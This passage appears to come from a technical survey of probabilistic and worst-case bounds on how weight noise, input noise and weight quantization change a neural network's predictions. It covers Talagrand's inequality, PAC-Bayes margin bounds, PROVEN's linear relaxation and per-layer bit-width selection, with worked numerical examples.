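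Talagrand's inequality avoids this growth for convex functions. *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (2019) discusses a form in which a convex 1-Lipschitz function of independent variables between 0 and 1 differs from its median by r or more with probability at most 4·exp(−r²/4), regardless of the number of variables. The coin-flip function is not a counterexample because it is not convex. *Equivalence of concentration inequalities for linear and non-linear functions* (2010) notes that such results need both convexity and a Lipschitz condition, while McDiarmid's inequality needs only the separate limits on each variable's effect.

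D_j is generally not convex in the weights of a ReLU network. A ReLU's output is convex in the weights that feed into it, but multiplying that output by a negative weight in a later layer makes it concave, and D_j combines convex and concave terms. The norm of a noise matrix is convex in its entries, so we can still use Talagrand's inequality to show that bounded errors rarely produce a matrix with an unusually large norm.

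A ReLU network is only locally Lipschitz in its weights, which is an obstacle even when the noise is Gaussian. With one unit per layer and no ReLU, the output is W_2·W_1·x, and its slope with respect to W_1 is W_2·x. Gaussian noise can make W_2 arbitrarily large, so no single Lipschitz constant L holds for every draw. One fix is to find a region that contains nearly all draws, establish a Lipschitz constant inside it, and add the probability that a draw falls outside it to the failure probability.

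Spectral norms define a convenient region. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *On ℓₚ-Gaussian-Grothendieck problem* (2020) shows that a broader class of quantities, which includes the spectral norm, is Lipschitz in the matrix entries. For the spectral norm, the Lipschitz constant is L = 1, so the norm of a Gaussian noise matrix rarely exceeds its mean by more than a few σ.

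### The perturbation lemma

Neyshabur and colleagues use spectral norms to bound the whole output deviation at once, including any mean shift. Let S_i be the spectral norm of W_i, R_i that of E_i, and h_i the clean features after layer i, with h_0 = x. Let C_i be the distance between the noisy and the clean features after layer i. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so

C_(i+1) ≤ (S_(i+1) + R_(i+1))·C_i + R_(i+1)·||h_i||.

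On the right-hand side, the disturbance from earlier layers passes through the noisy matrix, and the new noise acts on the clean features. These features have length at most S_1·S_2·…·S_i·||x||.

Now assume that R_i is at most S_i/T in every layer. Each layer then stretches the inherited disturbance by at most (1 + 1/T)·S_i. Since (1 + 1/T)^T is below 2.72, induction over the layers gives

||change in the logits|| ≤ 2.72·||x||·(S_1·S_2·…·S_T)·(R_1/S_1 + R_2/S_2 + … + R_T/S_T).

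The product of spectral norms is an upper bound on how much the network can amplify an input. The sum adds the relative size of each layer's noise. The bound holds for any disturbance that meets the assumption, whether or not it is random.

Chance enters through a tail bound for Gaussian matrices, which the paper takes from Joel Tropp. If no layer has more than H units, then

P(R_i > t) ≤ 2H·exp(−t²/(2Hσ²)).

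By the union bound over T layers, with probability at least 1/2 every R_i is at most σ√(2H·ln(4TH)). It remains to put this into the lemma and require the result to stay below m/2, since no single logit can change by more than the length of the whole change. If all layers have spectral norm S, this allows

σ ≤ m/(2 × 2.72·T·||x||·S^(T−1)·√(2H·ln(4TH))).

### Three layers of width 1,000

Suppose T = 3, all three matrices are 1,000 × 1,000 with spectral norm 3, the input has length 10 and the margin is 5. The product of the spectral norms is 27, so the lemma limits the change in the logits to 734 times the sum of the relative disturbances. This limit stays below 2.5, half the margin, if each noise matrix has a spectral norm of at most 0.0034. The tail bound on that norm is 137σ, so σ can be at most 0.000025. If the weights are roughly random, a spectral norm of 3 corresponds to weights of about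 0.05, which is about 1,900 times the largest allowed σ.

That value of σ is for a success probability of only 1/2. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million lowers σ modestly, to 0.000016.

Some of the looseness is easy to remove:

- The factor 2.72 allows for noise as large as a third of the weight matrix. For noise this small, the factor is nearly 1.
- Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience*, note that a square random matrix has a predictable spectral norm, which comes to about 2σ√H, or 63σ instead of 137σ.
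- Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that a flip requires the margin to be at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. The lemma's m/2 corresponds to a factor of 2.

With all three improvements, σ can reach 0.00019, now with a failure probability of one in a million. This σ is still only 0.4% of a typical weight. The bound remains loose because it assumes that every layer stretches both the signal and the noise as much as it can.

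A first-order estimate does not need this assumption. For small noise, D_j is approximately the sum of each weight's error times the slope of D_j with respect to that weight. This sum is normal, with a standard deviation of σ times the length of the gradient, the vector of all these slopes. Layer i's part of the gradient has a length equal to the length of the features entering the layer times the length of the gradient of D_j with respect to the layer's pre-activations.

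In the example, each layer contributes at most √2 × 9 × 10 ≈ 127, so the gradient has length at most 220. For 1,000 classes and a failure probability of one in a million, the flip bound then allows σ up to 0.0035. If the weight matrices behave like random ones, the gradient's length is about 28, and the bound allows σ up to 0.028.

| Calculation | Allowed σ | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation lemma | 0.000025 | Every input of length 10 or less with margin 5, probability 1/2 |
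| Lemma with sharper constants | 0.00019 | The same inputs, failure one in a million |
| First-order, longest possible gradient | 0.0035 | One input, estimate only |
| First-order, random-matrix gradient | 0.028 | One input, estimate only |

The last figure is over a thousand times the first, but it is too large for the approximation that produced it to be reliable. Noise of 0.028 is 60% of a typical weight. In a linear network with the same ratio of noise to weights, the product terms that the estimate ignores would add about 40% to the variance of D_j. The gradient also describes the network only while the input to each ReLU stays on the same side of zero. Finally, the estimate treats D_j as a normal variable with mean zero, so it ignores any shift in the mean.

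Gaussian concentration can make part of the estimate rigorous. At σ = 0.003 the noise matrices almost always have spectral norms below about 0.2, and in that region D_j is Lipschitz with a constant of about 250. Its random fluctuation around its mean therefore has a scale of at most 0.75. The worst-case shift in the mean is much larger. The first layer alone can shift D_j by 1,600σ, or 4.8, nearly the whole margin, if all its pre-activations are near zero and the later layers amplify the resulting shift as much as they can. I don't expect a trained network to come close to this case, but spectral norms alone cannot rule it out.

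### Why the lemma exists

Neyshabur and colleagues use noise only to bound a noiseless network's error on new data, through a family of results called PAC-Bayes.

A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a classifier with random weights. Before seeing the data, one chooses a distribution P over the weights. After training on n examples one chooses another, Q, which may depend on the data. With probability at least 1 − d over the training set, the average error of classifiers drawn from Q is at most their average training error plus

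2·√(2(KL + ln(2n/d))/(n − 1)).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. If P is a Gaussian centered at zero with standard deviation σ, and Q is the same Gaussian centered at the trained weights, KL is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². A network that tolerates a larger σ therefore has a smaller bound.

The margin allows a bound on the noisy networks' error to be turned into a bound for the original network. Neyshabur and colleagues keep only the draws of noise that change each logit by less than g/4, so the difference between any two logits changes by less than g/2. If the original network misclassifies a new input, every noisy copy they keep has a margin below g/2 on that input. If a copy has a margin below g/2 on a training example, the original network's margin on that example is below g. The original network's error on new data is therefore at most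 the fraction of training examples on which its margin is below g, plus a PAC-Bayes term. If the kept draws have probability at least 1/2, discarding the rest changes the KL divergence from KL to at most 2(KL + 1).

P must not depend on the trained weights, but the allowed σ depends on their spectral norms. The proof therefore repeats the argument for a grid of possible norms and takes a union bound over the grid. This step and the stricter g/4 condition lower σ further. For the example network with g = 5, the paper's formula gives a σ of about 0.0000045. The sum of the squared weights is near 6,750, so KL is about 160 trillion, and the bound on the error drops below 100% only with more than 2.6 quadrillion training examples.

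The example is unfavorable to norm-based bounds because its matrices resemble random ones, and Neyshabur and colleagues say that such bounds should not be expected to help with unstructured weights. But the bounds have also been loose for trained networks. *Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Margin Distribution* (Lyu, Wang and Zhou, 2018) reports that the product of spectral norms is in practice orders of magnitude larger than a classical bound that uses only the number of layers and units.

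The proof rescales all layers to the same spectral norm, using the fact that multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by ten and dividing another by ten leaves its outputs unchanged. This step does not carry over to a real device, where noise is added to the weights as stored. Stored layers with norms 1, 3 and 9 have the same product of norms as three layers of norm 3, but the sum of relative disturbances is 44% larger for the same σ, and the allowed noise is correspondingly smaller.

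### Conditions measured on each input

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the exponential growth with depth to worst-case alignment. Spectral norms in practice are around 2 or 3, so their product grows quickly, but a typical input does not align with the direction that each layer stretches most. They therefore fix the input before drawing the noise, so a draw that would flip the prediction on some other input no longer counts as a failure. In return, they require the failure probability at each input to be at most 1/√n instead of 1/2, which adds only a logarithmic factor.

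Their analysis first freezes the ReLUs, so that each unit stays on or off as in the clean network. It then adds the noise one layer at a time. Once the noise in the earlier layers is fixed, the noise in layer i changes a later pre-activation by a normal amount whose standard deviation is

σ × (length of the features entering layer i) × (length of the later unit's sensitivities to layer i).

This estimate has the same form as the first-order one, but its features include the noise from earlier layers, so it accounts for the product terms that the first-order estimate left out. A union bound extends it to all units and layers. The argument moves up the network one layer at a time. If the features and sensitivities in the lower layers have changed little, those in the next layer will probably change little too.

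To drop the assumption that the ReLUs are frozen, one must show that the noise would not switch any of them. Nagarajan and Kolter assume that every pre-activation is well away from zero on the training data, which they themselves call unrealistic. For instance, if the example network's first matrix is roughly random, its 1,000 pre-activations have a standard deviation of 0.47, and the one closest to zero typically has a magnitude of about 0.0006. Noise of 0.00006 per weight is enough to change it by as much as its own size. Requiring that no unit switch therefore brings σ back almost to the lemma's 0.000025. At σ = 0.003, about 20 of the 1,000 units would switch, but they are weakly active at most, so this alone seems unlikely to change many predictions.

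In experiments on networks of width 40 trained to recognize handwritten digits, most of the measured quantities were between 1 and 100 and grew with depth T as 1.57^T. The corresponding term with spectral norms reached between 1,000 and 100,000 and grew as 2.15^T. The term for the smallest pre-activation was far larger than either. Ignoring the half of the units with pre-activations closest to zero reduced it to about 100, but the bound is then no longer valid. With the full term included, the new generalization bound was orders of magnitude larger than earlier bounds at ordinary depths and became smaller than them only at 28 layers.

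Lyu and colleagues also replace norms with measurements on data. For each layer, they compare the length of the actual output with the largest length possible given the sizes of the weights and input. Their proof uses Markov's inequality at a failure probability of 1/2. To lower that probability to one in a million, the same argument would require about 700 times less noise, while the Gaussian tail bound would require 1.5 times less. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Mukherjee, 2020) proves further noise-resilience theorems and reports PAC-Bayes bounds that are smaller in experiments than others of the time and grow more slowly with width and depth.

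### Recent bounds and measured tolerance

The 2017 method is still used, largely unchanged. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) applies it to a network that ranks a language model's judgments by how confident one can be in them, with the same layer rescaling and the same tail bound at probability 1/2. *A PAC-Bayesian approach to generalization for quantum models* follows the same steps with a different matrix norm. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* uses the dependence on spectral norms to design a training method that lowers these norms by making the weight vectors within a layer less similar.

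Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, question the use of equal noise in every weight and of a loose concentration bound for spectral norms. They use a sensitivity matrix to describe how strongly each direction of weight noise affects the output, then choose more noise where the network is less sensitive. Their generalization bounds match or improve on the earlier ones. Choosing the noise helps prove a generalization bound, but it isn't possible when a given chip or rounding scheme determines the noise.

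Bounds need not grow exponentially with depth. For tanh networks with random Gaussian weights, *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) finds that multiplying layer-by-layer bounds gives exponential growth, but a better bound holds with high probability if the layers are very wide. This result depends on the weights being random, and training does not preserve that randomness.

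Measurements suggest that real networks tolerate far more noise than the lemma allows. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to the weights of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on a dataset with 100 classes. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, a group of weights that act together. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.2% at a noise level of 0.02, and to 56.2% at 0.05. The lemma's limit in the three-layer example is about 0.0005 times a typical weight. This comparison is rough because the networks differ. Also, a 2.1-point drop in accuracy shows only that at least 2.1% of predictions changed.

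Jacobson and colleagues also use PAC-Bayes more directly, because they want to deploy the noisy network itself and so need no margin to carry the bound over to a noiseless one. Their bound suggests training with more noise than the network will face, because extra training noise reduces the KL term. In the experiments, this helped most when the test noise was strong. At a test noise level of 0.07, training at 0.07 gave 59.4% accuracy and training at 0.08 gave 61.4%. These figures are not guarantees for any particular input.

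Adding a probability to a Lipschitz certificate may not make it more useful, as Kalita and Singh show for changes to the input. Suppose that the logits are L-Lipschitz in the input and that no change is longer than r. Markov's inequality then bounds the flip probability by the smaller of 2Lr/m and 1, where m is the logit margin. This bound is 1 when m is at most 2Lr, and when m is larger, the deterministic certificate already rules out a flip. The probabilistic version never improves on the deterministic one because it uses only the maximum length of the change.

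A similar mistake is possible with weight noise. In the example, the noise vector has three million entries and a length of about 1,700σ. Multiplying this length by the Lipschitz constant of 220 gives a bound that allows only σ = 0.000013, which is even smaller than the σ allowed by the original lemma. Gaussian concentration uses the same constant, but it also uses the fact that the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. For the random part alone, it allows a σ more than 200 times larger.

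Other approaches avoid a global Lipschitz constant, for instance by enclosing the network between linear functions or by sampling the noise. Kalita and Singh measure the largest movement of the logits for each calibration image, multiply it by √2, and use a high quantile of the results as a threshold. They certify a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold. The probability that an image is certified and its prediction still changes is at most a chosen level, and the observed rate stayed within that level in all 84 of their runs. The inequality behind the rule holds for any change in the logits, so the rule would also work for a fixed draw of weight noise, with the calibration images run through both the clean and the noisy network. But the guarantee is an average over images, and it requires new images to come from the same source as the calibration set.

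## Closed-form certificates from linear bounds on a network

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds the chance that random noise on a network's input changes its prediction. It does not treat weight noise, but much of it carries over to weights, and it is the clearest published combination of Hoeffding's inequality with a margin. It encloses a specific network, near a specific input, between two linear functions, then treats the lower one like a noisy linear layer. This avoids the norm-based bounds that make deep networks look so fragile.

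### A linear function below the margin

If noise changes each of the n coordinates of an input x0, such as an image, by at most r, the noisy inputs lie in a box around x0. Let g(x) be the top class's logit minus rival j's logit at input x, so g(x0) is the pairwise margin m_j. We want a linear function that stays below g everywhere in the box.

This technique, called linear relaxation, works on one ReLU at a time. Suppose that the value entering a ReLU ranges from l to u over the box. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is already linear there. Otherwise, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies above it, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below it. Working back from the logits, one puts in the lower line wherever a ReLU raises g and the upper line wherever it reduces g. Only a linear function of the input is left:

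g(x) ≥ v + Σ_i a_i(x_i − x0_i) for every x in the box.

Here v is the value of the linear function at the clean input. It is at most m_j, and the relaxation reduces the margin by the difference, m_j − v, in the same way that a mean shift does. PROVEN gets v and the slopes a_i from existing worst-case methods, including Fast-Lin, which uses parallel lines above and below each ReLU, and CROWN, which adapts the lower line to the ReLU's range.

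Now let the noise in the coordinates be independent and symmetric around zero. The sum on the right has variance proxy r²||a||², by Hoeffding's lemma. Corollary 3.2 of the paper, written for a threshold of zero, follows:

P(rival j catches up) ≤ exp(−v²/(2r²||a||²)) if v > 0.

If v is zero or negative, the corollary gives no guarantee. It covers one rival class at a time, so with ten classes, a failure probability of 0.01% per rival adds up to 0.09% for the whole prediction.

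The result does not really need symmetric noise, but it does need independence. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2019) remark in a later version of the paper that the result extends to correlated noise if the sum is symmetric. The shared coin flip from the noisy linear layer is a counterexample, because its sum is symmetric but always has magnitude r||a||_1.

The worst-case certificate uses the same linear function, whose minimum over the box is v − r||a||_1, so it requires v > r||a||_1. PROVEN at 99.99% confidence requires v ≥ 4.29·r||a||_2. For an image with 784 pixels, ||a||_1 is at most 28 times ||a||_2. If the linear function stayed the same as the box grew, PROVEN's certified radius could therefore be up to 6.5 times the worst-case radius.

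### Why the gain shrinks with depth

The measured gains are much smaller. Weng and colleagues computed the largest certifiable r for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They averaged each result over ten random test images and used CROWN to obtain the linear functions.

| Network | Worst-case radius | PROVEN, 99.99% | PROVEN, 5% | Gain at 99.99% |
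|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 | 76.1% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 0.03601 | 47.1% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 10.6% |

The gains are fairly stable, even though ten images is a small sample. Across 100 redraws of the ten images for the CIFAR network, the average gain was 10.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

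In the 5% column, v only has to exceed 0.32·r||a||_2, a thirteenth of what 99.99% confidence requires, yet the radius for the CIFAR network hardly changes. The limit therefore comes from the relaxation rather than the concentration term. At that radius, the relaxation is so loose that v is close to zero, and no choice of confidence level helps beyond it.

The looseness comes from the hidden units' ranges. If the value entering a ReLU ranges from −u to u, the upper line is u/2 too high at zero, so a wider range lowers the certified margin more. PROVEN applies Hoeffding's inequality only at the end, and the ranges l to u are still worst-case. A first-layer unit with 784 weights of size 0.05 has a range of about 39r on either side of its clean value, although uniform noise moves it with a standard deviation of only 0.8r. Each later layer's ranges build on the inflated ranges of the layer before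 it.

The 2019 version offers a similar hypothesis, that deeper networks have looser linear bounds and larger variance. The 5% column mainly supports the part about looser bounds. In the same version's results for convolutional networks, the gain varies widely. The certified radius is 3.5 times the worst-case radius for a two-layer network with arctan activations, but only 1.7% larger for a seven-layer network on TinyImageNet.

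Real networks tolerate more noise than these radii suggest. For a five-layer CIFAR network, the average certified radius is 0.00264. A random search with up to 300,000 draws of uniform noise of up to 0.02, more than seven times that radius, found a changed prediction for only 13 of 100 test images.

Later methods tighten the relaxation. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split the problem at a ReLU into one case where its input is negative and one where it isn't. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, and they add the probability bounds for the two cases. They prove that enough splitting settles the question for any ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with every split. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead uses sampling to narrow the ranges of the hidden units, and accounts for the risk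 that sampling makes a range too narrow.

### The three-sigma problem

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it can leave any box. The lower linear function is a valid bound inside the box, and its value under Gaussian noise is exactly normal, so Weng and colleagues use the normal distribution instead of Hoeffding's inequality. To keep the noise in the box, they limit its standard deviation to a third of r, citing the rule that 99.7% of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of the mean.

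That rule holds for each coordinate separately. If the noise is independent across the 784 coordinates of an MNIST image, all of them stay within three standard deviations with probability 0.9973^784, or about 12%. For the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR image, the probability is about 1 in 4,000.

On the other draws, the linear function may lie above g, so it proves nothing. The network may still predict the same class on nearly all of them, but a certificate can't assume so. As with any cutoff on the noise, the chance of exceeding it counts toward the failure probability:

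P(flip) ≤ P(the linear bound fails for some rival) + P(the noise leaves the box).

With the three-sigma limit, the second term alone is 88% for MNIST, and no certificate of this form could promise more than 12%.

The repair requires a fairly small change. Bringing the second term down to 0.005% with a union bound over the 784 pixels requires a box of about 5.4 standard deviations instead of 3, so for a box of the same size, the allowed standard deviation is about 45% smaller. Wang and Tsiotras likewise choose a box that contains unbounded noise with probability 1 − δ, and this δ must be counted in the failure probability.

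A better repair is to drop the box and bound the hidden units directly. Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, build a Gaussian certificate on CROWN for a small network that tests the fit of medical risk models. They set each hidden unit's range at 4.47 standard deviations. A union bound over 3,200 units then adds 0.025 to the failure probability, and the tail of the final linear function adds another 0.025. This approach also gives tighter hidden ranges than PROVEN. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation r/3, the first-layer unit described above would have a range of about 2r on either side instead of 39r.

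### One noisy layer of weights

With weight noise the input is fixed, and the unknowns are the weight errors. Suppose that only one layer is noisy, with errors E_ki of at most e. The features h entering it are the clean ones, so the layer's pre-activations are exactly linear in the errors. Only the ReLUs from that point on need relaxation. Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, derive linear bounds of this kind. For a pair of classes they give

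m_j + D_j ≥ v + Σ_k Σ_i q_k·h_i·E_ki,

where q_k is the slope for unit k of the noisy layer. The paper uses the worst case, which requires v > e||q||_1·||h||_1. If the errors are also independent with mean zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(rival j catches up) ≤ exp(−v²/(2e²||q||²||h||²)).

When the noisy layer is the last one, no relaxation is necessary, and this reduces to the earlier bound for a noisy linear layer.

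Noise in weights can cancel more than noise in pixels, because there are more weights. With 1,000 units, 1,000 features and equal products q_k·h_i, the probabilistic radius at 99.99% would be 233 times the worst-case one if the linear function stayed the same. But a larger e changes that function by widening the ranges of the ReLUs after the noisy layer, and the relaxation would again remove much of the gain.

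The certified worst-case radius shrinks quickly in earlier layers. In a ten-layer MNIST network, Weng, Zhao and colleagues certify robustness to weight errors of up to 0.0083 in layer 10, 0.0003 in layer 9, 0.000026 in layer 8 and 0.000002 in layer 7. They compare these radii with an attack that changes the weights of one layer to misclassify chosen images. The largest weight change in the attack was 0.073 in layer 10 and 0.042 in layer 7, a drop by a factor of only 1.7, while the certified radius fell by a factor of about 4,000. Weng, Zhao and colleagues read the shared trend as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable. That may be true, but most of the drop in the certified radius probably comes from the relaxation. The comparison is rough because the attack may not have found the smallest harmful change.

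*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler worst-case formula for the pairwise margin. An error of e per weight in one layer changes each of that layer's units by at most e||h||_1. Every later hidden layer multiplies this change by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights, and the last step multiplies the resulting bound by the sum of absolute differences between the two classes' weights. For noise in the last layer, the formula reduces to 2e||h||_1. The formula needs no relaxation, but the product of row sums grows with depth much as a product of spectral norms does.

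### Products of unknown errors

If two layers are noisy, the margin contains products of their errors, so the linear bound for one layer no longer applies. Weng, Zhao and colleagues handle this case with interval propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each unit through the remaining layers. This gives a valid worst-case bound, but Hoeffding's inequality cannot be applied to it because it contains no weighted sum of errors.

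Tsai and colleagues extend their formula to all layers by adding the layers' contributions, using the features the network computes when every weight is raised by its limit. The extended formula, as stated, can fail when later layers have negative weights. For example, a network could have an input of 1, two first-layer weights of 1, second-layer weights of 1 and −1, and two classes with equal last-layer weights. If every weight can change by 0.1, the formula limits the change in the pairwise margin to 0.044. But raising the first weight in the first layer to 1.1 and lowering the second to 0.9 allows a change of 0.08. Interval propagation avoids this mistake because it also tracks the lower limits.

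Independence between layers makes it possible to keep some cancellation. Consider a network with one hidden layer and noise in both layers of weights. Once the first layer's errors are fixed, the noisy hidden features are fixed too, and the last layer's errors contribute a sum with proxy 2e² times the squared length of those features. If interval propagation shows that this length is never more than H, the proxies of the two layers add, and

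P(rival j catches up) ≤ exp(−v²/(2e²(||q||²||x0||² + 2H²))).

Here v and q come from the relaxation with noise in the first layer only. Nagarajan and Kolter use the same kind of conditioning, layer by layer, for Gaussian noise.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves a probabilistic bound with Gaussian noise in every weight and bias of a network with one hidden layer. The noisy weights are clipped to between −2 and 2, so an error in a hidden unit can at most double on its way to the output. This turns the products into a plain sum. On every input in the unit box, the output changes by at most Σ c_q·|E_q|, where c_q is the largest influence of parameter q. Leaving out a small term for rounding, the probability that the change reaches a margin G is at most

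exp(−(G − 0.80σC)²/(2σ²D²)) if G > 0.80σC,

where C is the sum of the influences and D² the sum of their squares.

The term 0.80σC, the mean of the sum of absolute errors, acts as a mean shift. It is large because absolute values cannot cancel. In the smallest network the proof allows, the margin is 1.07 and σ is about 0.0005. With the paper's limits on C and D, the shift is 0.57, while the random part has a scale of 0.026. In exchange, the bound covers all inputs at once. It concerns whether the output exceeds a threshold anywhere in the box, not which class the network predicts. Soltanalian uses it to show that random weight noise does not make exact verification easy in general.

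Another approach covers the likely weights with boxes. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) considers networks whose weights follow a probability distribution learned from data. It samples intervals of weights, uses bound propagation to check that the output stays safe throughout each one, and computes the probability that the weights fall in the safe intervals. This allows noise in all layers but ignores cancellation within a box. The three-sigma problem also recurs on a larger scale. With a million independent Gaussian weights, a single box must extend about 5.5 standard deviations in each direction to contain 96% of the draws, and the check must succeed for the worst combination of weights inside it.

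## Rounding weights to fewer bits: bounds on changed decisions

Quantization stores a network's weights in fewer bits, usually by rounding each one to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Ferrara (2026) notes in *QuantiBias* that almost every widely used large language model runs in this form, often at a third to a fourteenth of its original size.

Rounding weights between −A and A to b bits places them on a grid with step Δ = 2A/2^b and moves each weight by at most Δ/2. Under the usual noise model, the rounding errors are independent and uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, so each has mean zero and variance Δ²/12. Each extra bit halves the step, which divides the variance by four.

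Rounding weights to a grid with step Δ gives the noisy linear layer again, with e = Δ/2. For the layer with 4,096 features of size 1 and Δ = 0.01, the change in the logit difference D_j has a standard deviation of 0.26.

### From a linear classifier to a deep network

Sakr, Patil and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning*, bound the mismatch probability, the chance that the rounded and original classifiers disagree on a random input. They start with a two-class linear classifier, which predicts by the sign of the score z = w·x. Their hardware rounds both the weights and the inputs, so the score becomes (w + q_w)·(x + q_x), where q_w and q_x are the rounding errors.

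The change in the score is q_w·x + w·q_x, plus the product q_w·q_x, which they drop because it is small. If the two grids have steps Δ_w and Δ_x, the change has variance

V = (Δ_w²||x||² + Δ_x²||w||²)/12.

The decision changes only if the noise is at least as large as |z| and has the opposite sign. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance that the noise is that large by V/z². The noise is symmetric, so only half of those cases have the harmful sign, and the flip probability is at most V/(2z²). Averaging over inputs gives

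mismatch probability ≤ (Δ_w²·mean(||x||²/z²) + Δ_x²·||w||²·mean(1/z²))/24.

If only the weights are rounded and they lie between −1 and 1, the number of bits needed for a mismatch probability of at most p is

b ≥ 1 + ½·log₂(mean(||x||²/z²)/(24p)).

For example, if the mean is 100 and p is 1%, this gives 5.35, so 6 bits are enough. Dividing p by four requires one more bit.

Charbel Sakr, Yongjune Kim and Naresh Shanbhag extend the argument to deep networks in *Analytical Guarantees on Numerical Precision of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They use the same kind of first-order estimate as the one for Gaussian noise. If G_j is the length of the gradient of the pairwise margin with respect to the weights, D_j has variance Δ²G_j²/12, and the same Chebyshev step, summed over rivals and averaged over inputs, gives

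mismatch probability ≤ mean over inputs of Σ_j Δ²G_j²/(24m_j²).

Rounding the activations, the values passed between layers, adds a second term of the same form. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for finding slopes during training, computes every G_j, so one pass over a sample of inputs is enough to evaluate the bound.

Because of the first-order estimate, the result for a deep network is an approximation that ignores products of errors and any mean shift.

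### Setting the bit widths

*Analytical Guarantees for Reduced Precision Fixed-Point Margin Hyperplane Classifiers* (Sakr, 2017) compares the probabilistic bound with simulations and a worst-case bound on a breast cancer dataset, using 500 training and 500 test samples. The table gives the number of bits each method requires when inputs and weights have the same precision.

| Classifier | Simulation | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound |
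|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Linear on second-order polynomial features | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Quadratic form | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Radial kernel | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The worst-case bound sometimes requires fewer bits because it covers only inputs with |z| above 1, while the probabilistic bound must also account for inputs close to the boundary.

Balancing the two terms of the bound saves more bits. For the linear classifier, it suggests giving the weights two more bits than the inputs, and in simulation, 2 bits for inputs and 4 for weights were enough. In their earlier paper, Sakr and colleagues estimate that bit widths chosen from their bounds reduce energy use by a factor of up to 5.3 compared with previous designs.

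The same idea sets the precision of each layer in a deep network. In *An Analytical Method to Determine Minimum Per-Layer Precision of Deep Neural Networks*, Sakr and Shanbhag note that a five-layer network with up to 16 bits per layer for weights and for activations has about a trillion (16^10) possible settings. They make every layer's term in the bound roughly equal, which leaves a single number to search over. A layer whose noise matters four times as much as another's in the bound gets one more bit.

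Sakr and Shanbhag (2018), in *Per-Tensor Fixed-Point Quantization of the Back-Propagation Algorithm*, do this calculation for a nine-layer network that classifies CIFAR-10's small color photographs. They raise the shared number of bits until the measured mismatch falls below 1%, which happens at 4 bits. The weights of the nine layers then get 11, 11, 12, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 and 7 bits, and the activations get between 4 and 8.

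The bound would not certify this choice. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the weight terms calculated from the published figures for the nine layers add up to about 1.16. This gives a bound of 116% on the mismatch probability, which was measured at under 1%. Bringing these terms below 1% would take four more bits per weight. The bound is therefore useful here for dividing bits among layers, while measurement determines the overall precision.

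Much of the looseness probably comes from averaging 1/m² over inputs. Suppose there are two classes, D has standard deviation 0.26 for every input, and margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The mean of 1/m² is then infinite. For a sample of 10,000 evenly spaced margins, the bound on the mismatch probability is about 560%, nearly all of it from the few smallest margins. By symmetry, each input's flip probability is at most 1/2, and applying this cap before averaging reduces the bound to 2.6%. If D is normal, the actual mismatch probability is 1.0%.

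### Three tails at a margin of five standard deviations

The choice of tail bound matters far more for a single input with a large margin. Suppose the margin is five standard deviations of D_j, or 1.31 in the example layer.

| Method | Flip probability for one rival | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Chebyshev | 2% | Known variance, symmetric D_j with mean zero |
| Hoeffding's lemma | 1.6% | Independent errors with mean zero and a known range |
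| Sub-Gaussian, proxy equal to the variance | 3.7 in a million | Independent errors that are exactly uniform |
| Normal tail | 2.9 in ten million | D_j exactly normal |

Chebyshev's bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. A variable that equals +5 or −5 standard deviations with probability 2% each, and zero otherwise, has the required variance and reaches the bound. Rounding errors that are uncorrelated but not independent could in principle behave this way, as in the coin constructions for the noisy linear layer.

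Hoeffding's lemma gives a hardly better bound at this margin, even though it relies on independence, because its variance proxy is three times the variance of a uniform error. The smaller proxy that Arbel and colleagues proved for uniform errors lowers the bound to a few in a million.

The gap between the methods widens with every bit. One more bit doubles a margin of five standard deviations to ten. Chebyshev's bound then falls from 2% to 0.5%, while the sub-Gaussian bound falls to its fourth power, about 2 in 10^22. The slides by Sakr and Shanbhag mention a second bound from the 2017 paper that, like the sub-Gaussian bound, falls double exponentially with the number of bits, and describe it as theoretically stronger but less practical.

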